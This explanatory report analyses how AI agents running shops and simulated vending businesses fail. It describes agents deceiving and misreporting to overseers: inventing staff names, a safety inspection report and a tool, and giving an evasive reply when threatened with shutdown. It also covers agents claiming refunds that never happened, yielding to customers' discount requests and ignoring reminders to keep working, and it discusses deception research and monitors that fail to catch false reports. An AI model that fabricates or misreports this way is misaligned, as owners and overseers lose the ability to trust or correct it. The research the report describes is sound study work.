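Anthropic and Andon Labs both attribute most of this to the way AI companies train models such as Claude to be helpful assistants. In an ordinary chat, the person making a request is also the person the model is meant to serve, so a habit of agreeing to reasonable requests works well. In a shop, the model is meant to serve the owner, who wants a high price and seldom speaks, but it spends its time answering many messages from customers who want a low one. A model that has learned to help whoever is asking will tend to side with the customer. People in the field call this tendency to agree with and please the other person sycophancy.

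Andon Labs is more confident than Anthropic that training the models to be helpful contributed to these problems. Anthropic at first only speculated that it did. Six months later, it wrote that it suspected this training lay behind many of the problems, and that the models had made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs called all its agents "very sycophantic" and thought it was often obvious that they had been trained as chatbots rather than to run a business.

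Andon Labs has some evidence for this. It saw the same tendency in all its agents, which ran on six language models, including ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of Claude. The agents gave discounts even when explicitly told not to, which suggests that they were not simply unaware of the owner's wishes. Reminders of the profit goal kept them on track, which is roughly what one would expect if they gave too much weight to whoever had spoken to them last.

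The requests that Claudius refused also fit the explanation. Lewis-Kraus told Texas Public Radio that employees asked it for fentanyl, methamphetamine, flails and broadswords, and that it was fairly good at turning them down. AI companies train their models to refuse requests that could hurt people, but a discount on a metal cube hurts only the shop's owner. If training decides when a model gives way, we should expect Claudius to be firmer about drugs than about discounts, as it was.

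This evidence does not isolate the training as the cause, because all the models that Andon Labs describes had been trained as assistants and it had no other kind to compare them with. The direction of the errors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because customers who write to a shopkeeper about prices nearly always want them lower. A gullible agent with no inclination to please anyone would receive many arguments for discounts and hardly any against, and would lose money in much the same way. Claudius did not always undercharge, either. CBS News saw a message from an employee who complained of paying $15 for 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet.

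Some of the failures may come from overload. The Decoder suggested that very long chat histories had overloaded the newsroom agent's context window, so that it could not follow its own rules. Petersson told Fortune in June 2026 that the agent is very good at a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" when people ask it for a hundred things in parallel. Overload could explain why an agent that had flatly refused to buy a PlayStation later bought one, after weeks of messages from dozens of people. It is a weaker explanation for Happy Hour, where Ben's request, the agent's sensible first reading and his correction all came within a few messages of each other.

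Lewis-Kraus came to think of the models as actors who improvise a role and respond to even very small cues. On this view, the journalists and employees were changing the shopkeeper's role. Someone who told Claudius about its communist roots was giving it a new character to play, and a customer who asked for trust scores was setting up a game in which the agent hands out high marks and generous terms. This is compatible with the training explanation, because a model that has learned to please people would be especially responsive to such cues. But it also implies that the right cues could make the same model a hard bargainer without retraining.

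A stern message from Andon Labs would make an agent more careful whether it wanted to please, believed whatever it heard or followed cues, so the success of reminders does not show which explanation is right. The training explanation covers where the habit came from, but not whether a shopkeeper who sides with customers out of helpfulness is incompetent or disloyal.

A more direct test would be to change the model's training and leave the shop alone. Anthropic raised the possibility of using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired behaviour, to favour sound business decisions. If a model trained this way stopped giving discounts in the same shop, with the same prompts and equally pushy customers, the explanation would look much stronger. For the second phase, Anthropic instead moved to newer versions of Claude, which it had not trained specifically to run a shop,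 and changed the agent's instructions, tools and colleagues at roughly the same time.

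## Invented payment details, people and documents

Claudius took payments through Venmo, an American app for sending money, and Anthropic reported that for a time Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Unlike the discounts customers talked it into, this mistake benefited nobody. People in the field call such an invention a hallucination. The word "fabrication" covers any false statement of fact that a model produces, whether or not the model has an aim in making it.

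Anthropic published no figure for losses from this mistake, but it could cost an owner money. Suppose a drink costs the shop $4 and sells for $6. If no Venmo account has the invented name, the payment fails, and the customer may ask for the right name or give up. If he gives up, the shop loses a $2 profit. If the name happens to belong to a stranger, the stranger gets the $6. The shop can hand over the drink anyway, which leaves it $6 worse off than an ordinary sale. It can also refund the customer $6 it never received, or tell him to get the money back from the stranger.

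Somebody also has to trace the payment. If an employee who earns $20 an hour spends ten minutes on this, it costs $3.33, more than the profit on the drink. Some customers will stop buying, because a shop that tells people to pay an unknown account looks much like a fraud. Anthropic's employees knew the shop was an experiment and could complain to the colleagues running it, so they were probably more forgiving than the public would be.

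Claudius had little excuse for guessing, since it could have kept the account name in its notes or asked Andon Labs' staff for it.

### Why language models make things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on hard exam questions, and traces the guessing to two stages of a model's development. A model first learns to predict text, and if it cannot learn to tell a false statement from a true one, it will sometimes produce the false one. An account name is a good example, since it follows no rule and a wrong one looks as plausible as the right one. Developers then optimise models to do well on tests, most of which reward guessing.

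Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better than "I don't know" however small p is. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, guessing is better only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 9, a student should answer only if he is at least 90% sure. A shopkeeper who gives out an account number is in a similar position, because a wrong number can lose the whole payment and checking it takes almost no effort. Training on tests with k = 0 does little to make a model that careful.

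Training models on human ratings of their answers can make fabrication worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so a plausible invention can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can avoid fabrication on every possible input, but also evidence that larger models can judge fairly well whether their own answers are right. A model may therefore have some sense that it is guessing and guess anyway, which makes it harder to tell whether a given fabrication was an honest mistake.

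### Sarah and the blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, though no such person worked there. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius became "quite irked", in Anthropic's words, and threatened to find another restocking service. That night, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs in person. It then began to act as though it were human.

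On the morning of 1 April, Claudius promised to deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The Decoder reproduced a Slack message in which it claimed to be standing at the vending machine. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius became alarmed about its identity and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

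Claudius eventually noticed that it was April Fools' Day. It then wrote notes about a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place. According to the notes, it learned there that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to some baffled employees and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic could not identify what triggered the episode or explain how Claudius recovered. Being told that it was using email when it was on Slack might make an agent doubt its surroundings, but that does little to explain why Claudius said it would wear a blazer.

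Anthropic did not report a financial loss from these two days either. Breaking with Andon Labs could have left the fridge empty, but Claudius never acted on its threat. The invented meeting was a less obvious danger because Claudius relied on its notes to remember past events, and a false entry could have misled it long after the conversation that produced it. A false bank balance or supplier's price in those notes would have been far more expensive.

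### The cart tool, the pricing team and the inspection report

Andon Labs wrote that deception "can be hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness". Its agents sometimes gave customers false information about their orders, usually because the facts had dropped out of the context window or the agent had forgotten to check them. In most of these cases, the agent apologised and corrected itself when challenged, but a few other cases looked more deliberate.

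In one, Axel of Andon Labs asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it was operating Amazon's website without a visible browser. The agent said it used a script that logged into the company's account, put the product in the cart and stopped at the last page, where a person had to confirm the order. It had no such tool. Axel asked for more detail, and the agent gave it. He then said he didn't think the tool existed and asked whether the agent was lying. The agent denied lying and said the script ran on a separate server, so it didn't appear in the list of tools. It also gave the script a name and listed its inputs.

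Axel finally warned that Andon Labs might replace the underlying model, monitor it intensely or shut the system down, and asked the agent if it was absolutely sure. The agent did not answer. It promised to stop preparing carts "to avoid confusion" and asked for someone to order a $299 Apple Watch. If Andon Labs had believed the agent, the direct harm would probably have been small, perhaps some delayed orders while people looked for carts that nobody had filled.

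The other two cases involved gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Lukas of Andon Labs complained that prices might favour the company's staff and asked who made sure they were fair. The agent described a pricing and finance team with four roles and said that at least two of its members reviewed every price change. When Lukas asked for their names, the agent wrote in its reasoning, the text a model produces before its reply, that it had none to give and should not fabricate real names. It then made up four names and presented them to Lukas as members of the team.

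This could do more harm than the cart tool. An owner who thinks two people review every price has little reason to check prices himself, and these agents often sold at a loss.

Lukas also asked the agent for the latest monthly safety inspection document, which did not exist. In its reasoning, the agent noted that it had no such file and considered asking where the document was or saying that it was still looking. It decided to give him a summary because he was persistent. Its reply included an invented link and described an inspection on 31 July 2025 that had found no fire hazards, only some worn cabinet hinges that had since been repaired. It also said it had emailed him the document, although it had just acknowledged in its reasoning that it could not send email. If an owner relied on this report and skipped a real inspection, an undetected wiring fault could cause a large financial loss.

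### Three readings of a false statement

We can read each of these statements in three ways. The agent may have filled a gap in its knowledge without realizing that it was making something up. It may have known, or at least suspected, that the statement was false and made it anyway to satisfy the person asking. Or it may have been hiding a failure so that it wouldn't be corrected or replaced.

| Reading | What the agent was after | Evidence that would support it |
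|---|---|---|
| Gap filled without awareness | An answer | It gives the same false answer to a neutral question when nothing depends on it |
| Falsehood to satisfy the asker | The asker's approval | It tells the truth once the asker makes clear that "no" is an acceptable answer |
| Concealment to protect the agent | Avoiding blame, retraining or shutdown | It lies more when it expects to be punished for the truth, even if the asker would welcome the truth |

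The Venmo account and Sarah fit the first reading best. Nobody had asked for a different account or a new colleague, and neither invention protected Claudius from anything. The meeting with security fits less well, because it gave Claudius an excuse for a day of odd behaviour. But Claudius also recorded the meeting in its own notes, which would be strange if it had knowingly invented the meeting only to fool other people.

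The reasoning text shows that the model knowingly invented the four names and the inspection report. It recorded that it lacked the names and the file, then supplied both. It also returned several times to what the user wanted and never mentioned what might happen to the agent if it told the truth. This supports the second reading. Andon Labs reached a similar view of its cases as a whole, writing that in "practically all" of its examples of deception the agent had fabricated something to please a customer. In the 2026 simulations, by contrast, stronger models lied to suppliers and customers for profit.

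However, the people asking in all three cases worked for Andon Labs, which was responsible for the shops. An owner can at least see the missing money in the accounts when an agent gives away a discount to please a customer, but the owner's check on the agent fails if it invents a document to please its overseer. Asking the agent more questions may then only lead it to invent more.

An agent can also knowingly make a false statement without being disloyal. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned about the inspection, it checked whether its rules forbade making up data, concluded that they did not, and seemed to treat a placeholder as an acceptable substitute for the real document. A human clerk who did this would be dishonest, but he might also be so confused about the purpose of a safety report that the owner would call him incompetent.

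The reasoning text is also imperfect evidence. Andon Labs asked its reasoning models to summarize their thinking, and acknowledged that a more capable model could leave its real motives out of the summary. A summary that contains an admission, as this one did, is more convincing than one that contains nothing suspicious.

The cart tool is the hardest case to classify, because Andon Labs published the agent's messages but not its reasoning. Halstead and Westover, who studied false claims by another OpenAI model, o3-mini, note that without visible reasoning it can be unclear whether to blame hallucination, sycophancy or deliberate deception. The agent's evasive reply to the threat of shutdown looks like concealment, but it had told the same story before anyone threatened it, and Andon Labs had never seen an agent refuse to be shut down. An agent may also defend a falsehood without knowing it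 is false, as Claudius apparently did when it grew angry about Sarah, whom it had invented.

An apology is not good evidence of innocence, because a sycophantic agent will apologise whenever someone seems displeased.

In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a language model monitors for deception and may report it only when the evidence clearly rules out plausible innocent explanations. The cart tool would probably not count as deception under this rule, though by the same rule this would not certify the agent as honest.

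Other tests of GPT-5 do not settle the question. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 took covert actions in an average of 2.46% of cases across 24 test environments, compared with 5.12% for the older o3. GPT-5 can evidently deceive people, but it rarely did so in these tests.

A better test would check that the agent can answer correctly before giving it a reason to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this for customer-service agents. It first asks the model a neutral question, such as whether a customer is owed a refund, and examines the model's later claims for deception only if the answer is correct. The model then talks to the customer with a business incentive to deny the refund but no instruction to lie. A control without the incentive measures how often the model makes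 false claims anyway. Of the 18 models tested, some rarely lied under the incentive alone, while others lied in several kinds of business.

A single conversation can't show whether GPT-5 was ignorant of its tools or concealing what it knew, but Andon Labs could run a similar test with the cart tool. It could ask GPT-5 in a fresh conversation to list its tools, then repeat Axel's questions with and without the threat of shutdown, and with and without a hint that he was happy to fill the cart himself. If the model listed its tools correctly but still invented the script, ignorance would be a poor explanation. If it invented the script much more often under threat, concealment would be more likely.

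### How often agents misreport their work

If an agent says it sent a refund that the customer never got, the shop's owner may not care why. Much of the recent research leaves motive aside for this reason. *MCAIR* (2026) makes two yes-or-no judgments, whether the agent completed the task and whether its final report says it did. It calls the report unfaithful if the report says the agent completed a task that it didn't. It avoids the word "deception" because the word is ambiguous.

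The study closest to a shop, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In some, the agent told a customer that it had processed a refund or return, but the database had no record of one. Such claims made up 45% of the agents' failures in the airline tasks and about 47% in retail. Most conversations succeeded, so the false claims occurred in roughly one conversation in ten in both businesses.

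In telecom tasks, false claims accounted for only 3% of failures. The simulated customer there could check whether the agent had done what it said. This may explain the low share, though Advani warns that one such business, with 15 false claims in all, is too little evidence. If so, letting customers see their order's status would be a fairly inexpensive way to protect a shop.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce false claims. Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which was trained to reason at length, had the highest rate of them. Advani found that the model used its reasoning to argue that the requested action should have succeeded instead of checking whether it had.

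Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested twelve newer models on a different kind of work, reviewing sets of files. They checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file, even though reading a single line was enough to count as looking at it. The agent claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only about a fifth.

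The agents made these false claims even though all the files fitted in their context windows and nobody had pressed them to give a pleasing answer, which weakens two excuses that might apply to Claudius. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had looked at every file. The tasks were much harder than a shopkeeper's check on whether one parcel has arrived. Smyth and colleagues designed them to be demanding, and they caution against applying the rates to other work.

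They suspect that training rewards the appearance of finished work. If a grader sees only a convincing summary, an agent that claims to have read forty files gets the same reward as one that read them, with far less effort. This is close to Kalai and colleagues' explanation for invented facts, except that theirs involves a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers rather than a grader who can't tell whether the agent did the work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by o3, and responded by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

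Some of these false reports are probably honest mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and announced that it was done. An agent like this has done most of the work and misjudged the rest, whereas the agent that invented the safety inspection had done none of the work. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in the study.

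User complaints show that agents also invent things like the cart tool outside tests. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 10.3% of the reports were about agents misstating what they had done, and 3.1% were about agents misstating their tools or abilities. People post about the failures they notice, so these figures don't measure how often agents do either. Luna, the agent at the San Francisco store, also made false statements in 2026.

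A second model may not reliably catch the false reports. Andon Labs uses language models to watch its agents but acknowledges that they see only part of the conversation and often can't verify what an agent says. More context may not be enough. Advani gave five models transcripts of the customer-service conversations and asked whether the agent had completed its task. The models tended to believe confident closing messages, even when they also had the full specification of the task. When the best of them flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 13% of the false claims, hardly better than picking at random. A simple program trained on word patterns caught 72%, but half of the conversations it flagged were false alarms, so somebody would still have to look up the refunds.

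## How agents lost the thread over long runs

In the simulation that preceded Project Vend, some agents stopped running the shop altogether, which is a worse failure than wrongly claiming to have sent a refund. They declared the business closed, or spent months of simulated time threatening a supplier while the goods they had paid for were in the storeroom.

Backlund and Petersson built Vending-Bench to test long-run coherence, the ability to keep pursuing one goal sensibly over thousands of steps. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that this ability was the one language models still lacked. Every job in the simulation was easy by itself, so when an agent managed well for weeks and then failed, it was probably not because a task was too hard.

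### The first Vending-Bench

Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate a machine with twelve slots. It could email wholesalers, search the web, and check its bank balance and storeroom. For physical jobs, such as filling the machine, setting prices and collecting cash, it sent written instructions to a second agent. Each tool use moved the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

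The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its own history, or perhaps 20,000 English words. Most runs used around 25 million tokens, so the agent soon could no longer see nearly everything it had read or written. To compensate, it could save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. Backlund and Petersson ran each of the nine models five times and scored it on net worth, which included cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at wholesale prices.

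For each product, OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the formula that stood in for customers with a normal level of daily sales B, a reference price r, and an elasticity e, a negative number that measures how strongly sales react to price. Backlund and Petersson describe the rule in words, but expected sales at a price p come to roughly

B × (1 + e × (p − r)/r) × S × W × C

Here S adjusts for the day of the week and the month, and W for the weather. C rewards a good variety of products and can cut sales by up to half if the machine offers too many. The simulation then adds random noise, rounds the result, and caps it at the number of items in the machine.

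Suppose a drink costs the agent $1.00 and has a reference price of $2.00, normal sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −2, and the other factors are all 1. At $2.00 the agent sells 10 drinks and makes a profit of $10 a day. If it cuts the price by a quarter to $1.50, sales rise by half to 15, but it makes only 50 cents on each, so profit falls to $7.50. At $1.25 it sells 17 or 18 drinks and makes less than $5. An agent that judged its prices by how fast the machine emptied would think each cut had worked.

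GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, priced its items too low. It sold an average of 473 items per run, more than the 344 sold by the one person who played the simulation for comparison, but its net worth rose by only $82, or about 17 cents per item. The person gained $344, or $1.00 per item. GPT-4o mini's runs lasted about a month longer, which added roughly $60 in fees, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

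### Good averages and very bad runs

The human player had never seen the task and worked at it for five hours through a chat window, typing messages and choosing tools as a model would. Backlund and Petersson reported these results for all ten shopkeepers:

| Shopkeeper | Mean final net worth | Worst run | Mean items sold | Mean days until sales stopped | Mean days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
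| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | Still selling when the run ended on day 67 | Not applicable |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 8 | 32 |
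| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 104 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 118 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human on average, partly because its runs covered more simulated time. But at the human's pace of about $5 a day, even 102 days of trading would have earned only about $524, compared with Sonnet's average gain of $1,718. In its best run, Sonnet tracked how many units of each product remained and how fast they sold, and unlike the human, it noticed that sales rose at weekends.

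The score somewhat overstates Sonnet's performance because it values unsold goods at what the agent paid for them. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than the original $500 in cash. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low instead of refilling it from the storeroom. A real owner might have struggled to turn that stock back into cash.

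Sonnet was also unreliable. It increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in the worst it sold nothing and ended with $476. The owner's realised loss in that run was only $24, all from daily fees. But if a competent shopkeeper would have ended with the human's $844, the agency loss was $368, of which $344 was profit the agent never tried to earn. The accounts of such a shop would look harmless, with no bad trades and a slightly lower balance each day.

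### From a delivery date to the FBI

Most of the breakdowns began when an agent assumed that its stock had arrived before it had. Suppliers gave an expected delivery date for each order, and on the morning of that date the agent told the second agent to fill the machine. The simulation often delivered later in the day, so the storeroom was still empty and the second agent reported an error. The first agent then looked for an explanation, such as a broken system or a dishonest supplier, and tried to deal with that. It rarely went back to selling, even after the delivery arrived.

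A person would have recovered easily by checking the storeroom again that evening or waiting for the email that announced the delivery.

In Sonnet's worst run, it made the mistake about the delivery and also misread the condition for the business failing as ten days without sales, when it was actually ten days without paying the fee. It searched for the vending machine's support team and wrote to an executive team about a critical system failure, though neither team existed. Then it announced that it had closed the business.

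The simulation had no way to close a business, so it went on charging $2 a day. Sonnet took these charges for theft. It addressed an email to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report an "automated cyber financial crime". When an automatic message reminded it to continue its mission, it refused, saying that the business was dead and that this was now a matter for law enforcement. After further reminders, it wrote a mock entry in a federal crime database, and later a notice that the business was physically non-existent and its quantum state had collapsed. The agent spent nearly two-thirds of the run's 1,076 messages in this condition, with $476 still in the bank.

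The worst o3-mini run started the same way but failed less dramatically. After trying to find someone who could fix the missing delivery, the agent stopped calling its tools correctly. A model calls a tool by writing a command in a fixed format, which the surrounding software recognises and carries out. The agent instead wrote that it would now use the tool for advancing to the next day, without writing the command, so nothing happened. It wrote much the same sentence after each reminder for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

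Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom before a delivery arrived and concluded that the supplier had kept its $272.50. The goods later reached the storeroom, but the model did not check again and wrote to the supplier every day. It first gave 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually cut this to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50, including $30,500 for "total business destruction".

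Gemini 1.5 Pro concluded that it had only a few dollars left when it still had about half of its opening balance. In another Sonnet run, sales were poor because the agent did not understand how to stock the machine, but it blamed the machine's location and began researching permits for a new site.

Agents did occasionally recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, and about 700 messages later it was begging for something to do, offering to search for cat videos. It then began to narrate its situation as a story, during which it looked at an old email and noticed from the date that the goods had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales. That email had been in its inbox for hundreds of messages, so in this run at least, the agent had the information it needed but lacked the judgment to look for it.

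These agents had no customers to talk to, so their failures cannot have come from the eagerness to please customers that may explain many of the office discounts. They did write to suppliers, whose replies GPT-4o wrote, but one agent threatened a supplier with legal annihilation. Sonnet did not obey the reminders to carry on, which were the only requests it received in its last several hundred messages. A model too eager to please would hardly have done either. Removing a shopkeeper's eagerness to please would therefore not prevent losses like these. It might not prevent all underpricing either, since GPT-4o mini undercharged although nobody had asked it for a discount.

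### Did the agents run out of memory?

Full memory does not seem to explain why the agents failed. Language models tend to handle long inputs worse than short ones, so Backlund and Petersson tested whether this could account for the breakdowns. They reasoned that if it did, agents should get worse while the text in view was still growing, and hold steady once it reached the 30,000-token cap. But seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory was full, and Sonnet did so 51 days after. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, where 1 means the two moved together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated.

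In a direct test of memory size, GPT-4o mini did best with 10,000 tokens, worse with 30,000 and worst with 60,000. It used its note-taking tools about equally often in all three set-ups, although an agent that can see less of its past has more reason to write things down. All the models could accept at least 100,000 tokens, so none was close to its technical limit.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because it comes from nine pairs of averages, which can hide how individual runs went. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, four of the five runs failed within a few days and one did well, so its mean of 15 days of sales describes none of them. The low figure also depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which took 111 days to fill its memory and stopped selling after 25. The correlation for the other eight models is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and worst results in the table are identical,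 which suggests that they may come from a single run.

A correlation of 0.81 would not prove the suspicion, either. Models differ in how much text they write each simulated day. A model that writes little fills its memory late in simulated time, and if breakdowns tend to come after a certain number of messages, it also breaks down late. The two dates would then be correlated even if memory had nothing to do with the failures.

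An agent starts to forget once its memory is full, because each new message then pushes an old one out of view. If a shopkeeper failed because it had forgotten its supplier's terms or its own plans, it would fail after that date, as most of these models did. Backlund and Petersson's comparison therefore counts against the idea that too much text confused the agents, but much less against the idea that they had forgotten something they needed. The best evidence against forgetting comes from the individual runs. The agent usually misread the supplier's confirmation within a few days of receiving it, and Haiku could have found its goods at any time by looking in the storeroom.

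A later paper, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), attributes long-run decline to the number of steps an agent takes rather than the length of its input. If each step succeeds with probability p and every step must succeed, an agent gets through n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% reliability per step, it would complete 2,000 steps without an error only 13.5% of the time. The paper adds that the risk per step increases as a run goes on, which makes long runs worse than this formula implies. It also found that limiting how much text the agent could see made the decline steeper, the opposite of what happened to GPT-4o mini. The GPT-4o mini result is weak evidence against this finding, since it comes from five runs per setting with one small model. The tasks also differed, so how much memory a shopkeeper should have remains an open question.

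A shop is more forgiving than a chain of steps that must all succeed, because the shopkeeper can usually repair a mistake. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one step out of a thousand. If it notices and corrects nine out of ten of these errors, its chance of getting through 2,000 steps without a lasting error would rise from 13.5% to about 82%. Most of the agents in Vending-Bench made errors that a person would occasionally make, but their runs were ruined because they could not recover. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, similarly describes the Vending-Bench results as showing large differences between runs and sudden derailments instead of a smooth decline.

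Vending-Bench has other limits as a measure of how often an AI shopkeeper would fail. The failure rate partly reflects the simulation's design, because every agent faced awkward delivery timing each time it ordered. Deliveries at dawn would presumably have led to fewer breakdowns, though the agents' reactions still matter because real suppliers are late too. The human played only once. The player thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however often they repeated the task, which is plausible but only their opinion.

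When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and got stuck waiting day after day, apparently because it was under no pressure to act. When they raised the fee to $5, every run ended within 100 days.

### Escalating messages between agents

In the office shops, people restocked the fridge and stepped in when something went wrong. No agent there is known to have abandoned its business for good, but agents that worked together sometimes drifted into conversations that had little to do with selling snacks.

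During the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that Claudius and its chief executive, Seymour Cash, had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Seymour Cash proclaimed "eternal transcendence" and summed up almost 13 hours of work as growth from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" on four continents. Claudius called this the pinnacle of achievement and replied with a list of metrics that included 27 notes chronicling the journey. Anthropic compared the episode to a "spiritual bliss" state it had already described in Claude models. More forceful instructions eventually stopped the behavior.

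At one of Andon Labs' own sites, customers were asking for refunds, which staff handled by hand, and for a while no staff responded. The chief executive there, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, recorded that half an hour had passed without an answer. It called this a nuclear payment apocalypse and the annihilation of its empire, and it filled the system with notes and tasks that Andon Labs considered practically meaningless. Half an hour is an ordinary wait for a colleague's reply, but the agent reacted much as the simulated shopkeepers had reacted to their missing stock.

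Such language seems to reinforce itself. A model's next message partly continues the style of the text before it, so each dramatic message makes another more likely. Andon Labs noticed that the exaggeration grew as agents exchanged messages with other agents or with themselves, and that agents were consistently more grandiose with each other than with customers. When a customer suggested that the shop sell gym passes, one agent estimated that they could bring in over $500 a month at zero risk, and the chief executive called the idea an "empire transformation". At night, no customers were asking plain questions, such as where a missing drink was, which would at least have interrupted the pattern.

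Flattery may have contributed here, unlike in Vending-Bench, because each agent had the other to please. Claudius and Seymour Cash praised each other without restraint. But flattery doesn't explain the payment crisis, where the chief executive was reasoning mostly to itself and wrote nothing pleasant.

Neither company reported what these episodes cost. The direct loss was probably small, a night's computing and some useless notes. Andon Labs was more concerned that in extreme cases the sense of urgency made agents stop using their tools efficiently, and that an agent that thinks in terms of nuclear crises might one day be misunderstood. It never saw an agent act on such language. Messages also don't always get worse over time. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that misaligned messages became rarer over a simulated year of trade among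 many agents, contrary to its prediction, which was based on earlier evidence.

Researchers have begun looking for ways to catch breakdowns early. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines a "meltdown" as a change from coherent but wrong behaviour to incoherent loops, self-contradiction and invented tool results. It proposes detecting meltdowns by measuring the entropy of an agent's recent tool calls, which is how varied and unpredictable they are. Such a monitor only works when the agent is making tool calls, so a run like o3-mini's 1,300 messages without any would need a separate and much simpler alarm.

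### Newer models in longer simulations

The models tested in the first Vending-Bench are now old. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the benchmark's successor runs each model for a simulated year and scores it on its final bank balance. Other groups have since built their own simulated shops. In these simulations, newer models seldom collapse as dramatically as Sonnet did, but many still do less and less as the year goes on, or stick to a bad plan.

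*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run an online store for 365 simulated days. The store held no stock. It bought each product from a supplier when a customer ordered it, and received the customer's money only after delivery. A refund or bad review could arrive days after the order that caused it, so the agent had to connect it to an earlier decision. Each run began with 2,000 yuan in cash, a 1,000-yuan deposit and room for 50 products, and the agent could act every 12 simulated hours. Demand came from the sales histories of 98,843 real products. Again, customers could not talk to the agent.

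Each model ran the store three times with a simple set of tools called ReAct and three times with Hermes, which adds better memory, planning and the ability to write code, for a total of 48 runs. The best combination, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, finished with an average of 59,460 yuan. That was 27.3% of the 217,610 yuan averaged by three people with no experience of online selling. A simple program that followed fixed rules made 24,480 yuan, beating six of the 16 combinations of model and tools.

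Shi and colleagues measured how persistently each shopkeeper worked. For every 30-day stretch of the year, they calculated the share of 12-hour windows in which the shopkeeper used at least one tool, then took the lowest share as its score. All the humans scored 100%, while the agents ranged from 10.6% to 99.4%. Qwen3.7-Max with ReAct used tools in 68% of windows in its best quarter but only 23% later on. As its activity fell, it devoted a larger share of its remaining work to checking for problems with suppliers and seldom looked for new products.

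In one run, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its store could not recover, although it could still have taken useful actions. It took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 windows. The agents that declared their vending machines dead behaved similarly, but they also wrote to the authorities.

Better memory did not prevent this, and sometimes a false memory caused it. On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max recorded that the simulation would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty places in its store with 83 days left, and noticed the error only after day 285 had passed. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that if it removed its weaker products, their customers would buy the remaining ones. In this simulation each product drew its own customers, so every removal lost sales. The agent went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. It removed them calmly over about nine months, whereas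 the agents in Vending-Bench had mistaken a late delivery for a disaster within a few days.

On average, Hermes raised final net assets by 53.3% over ReAct, though Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse with it. Hermes adds several abilities at once, so the gain can't be credited to memory alone.

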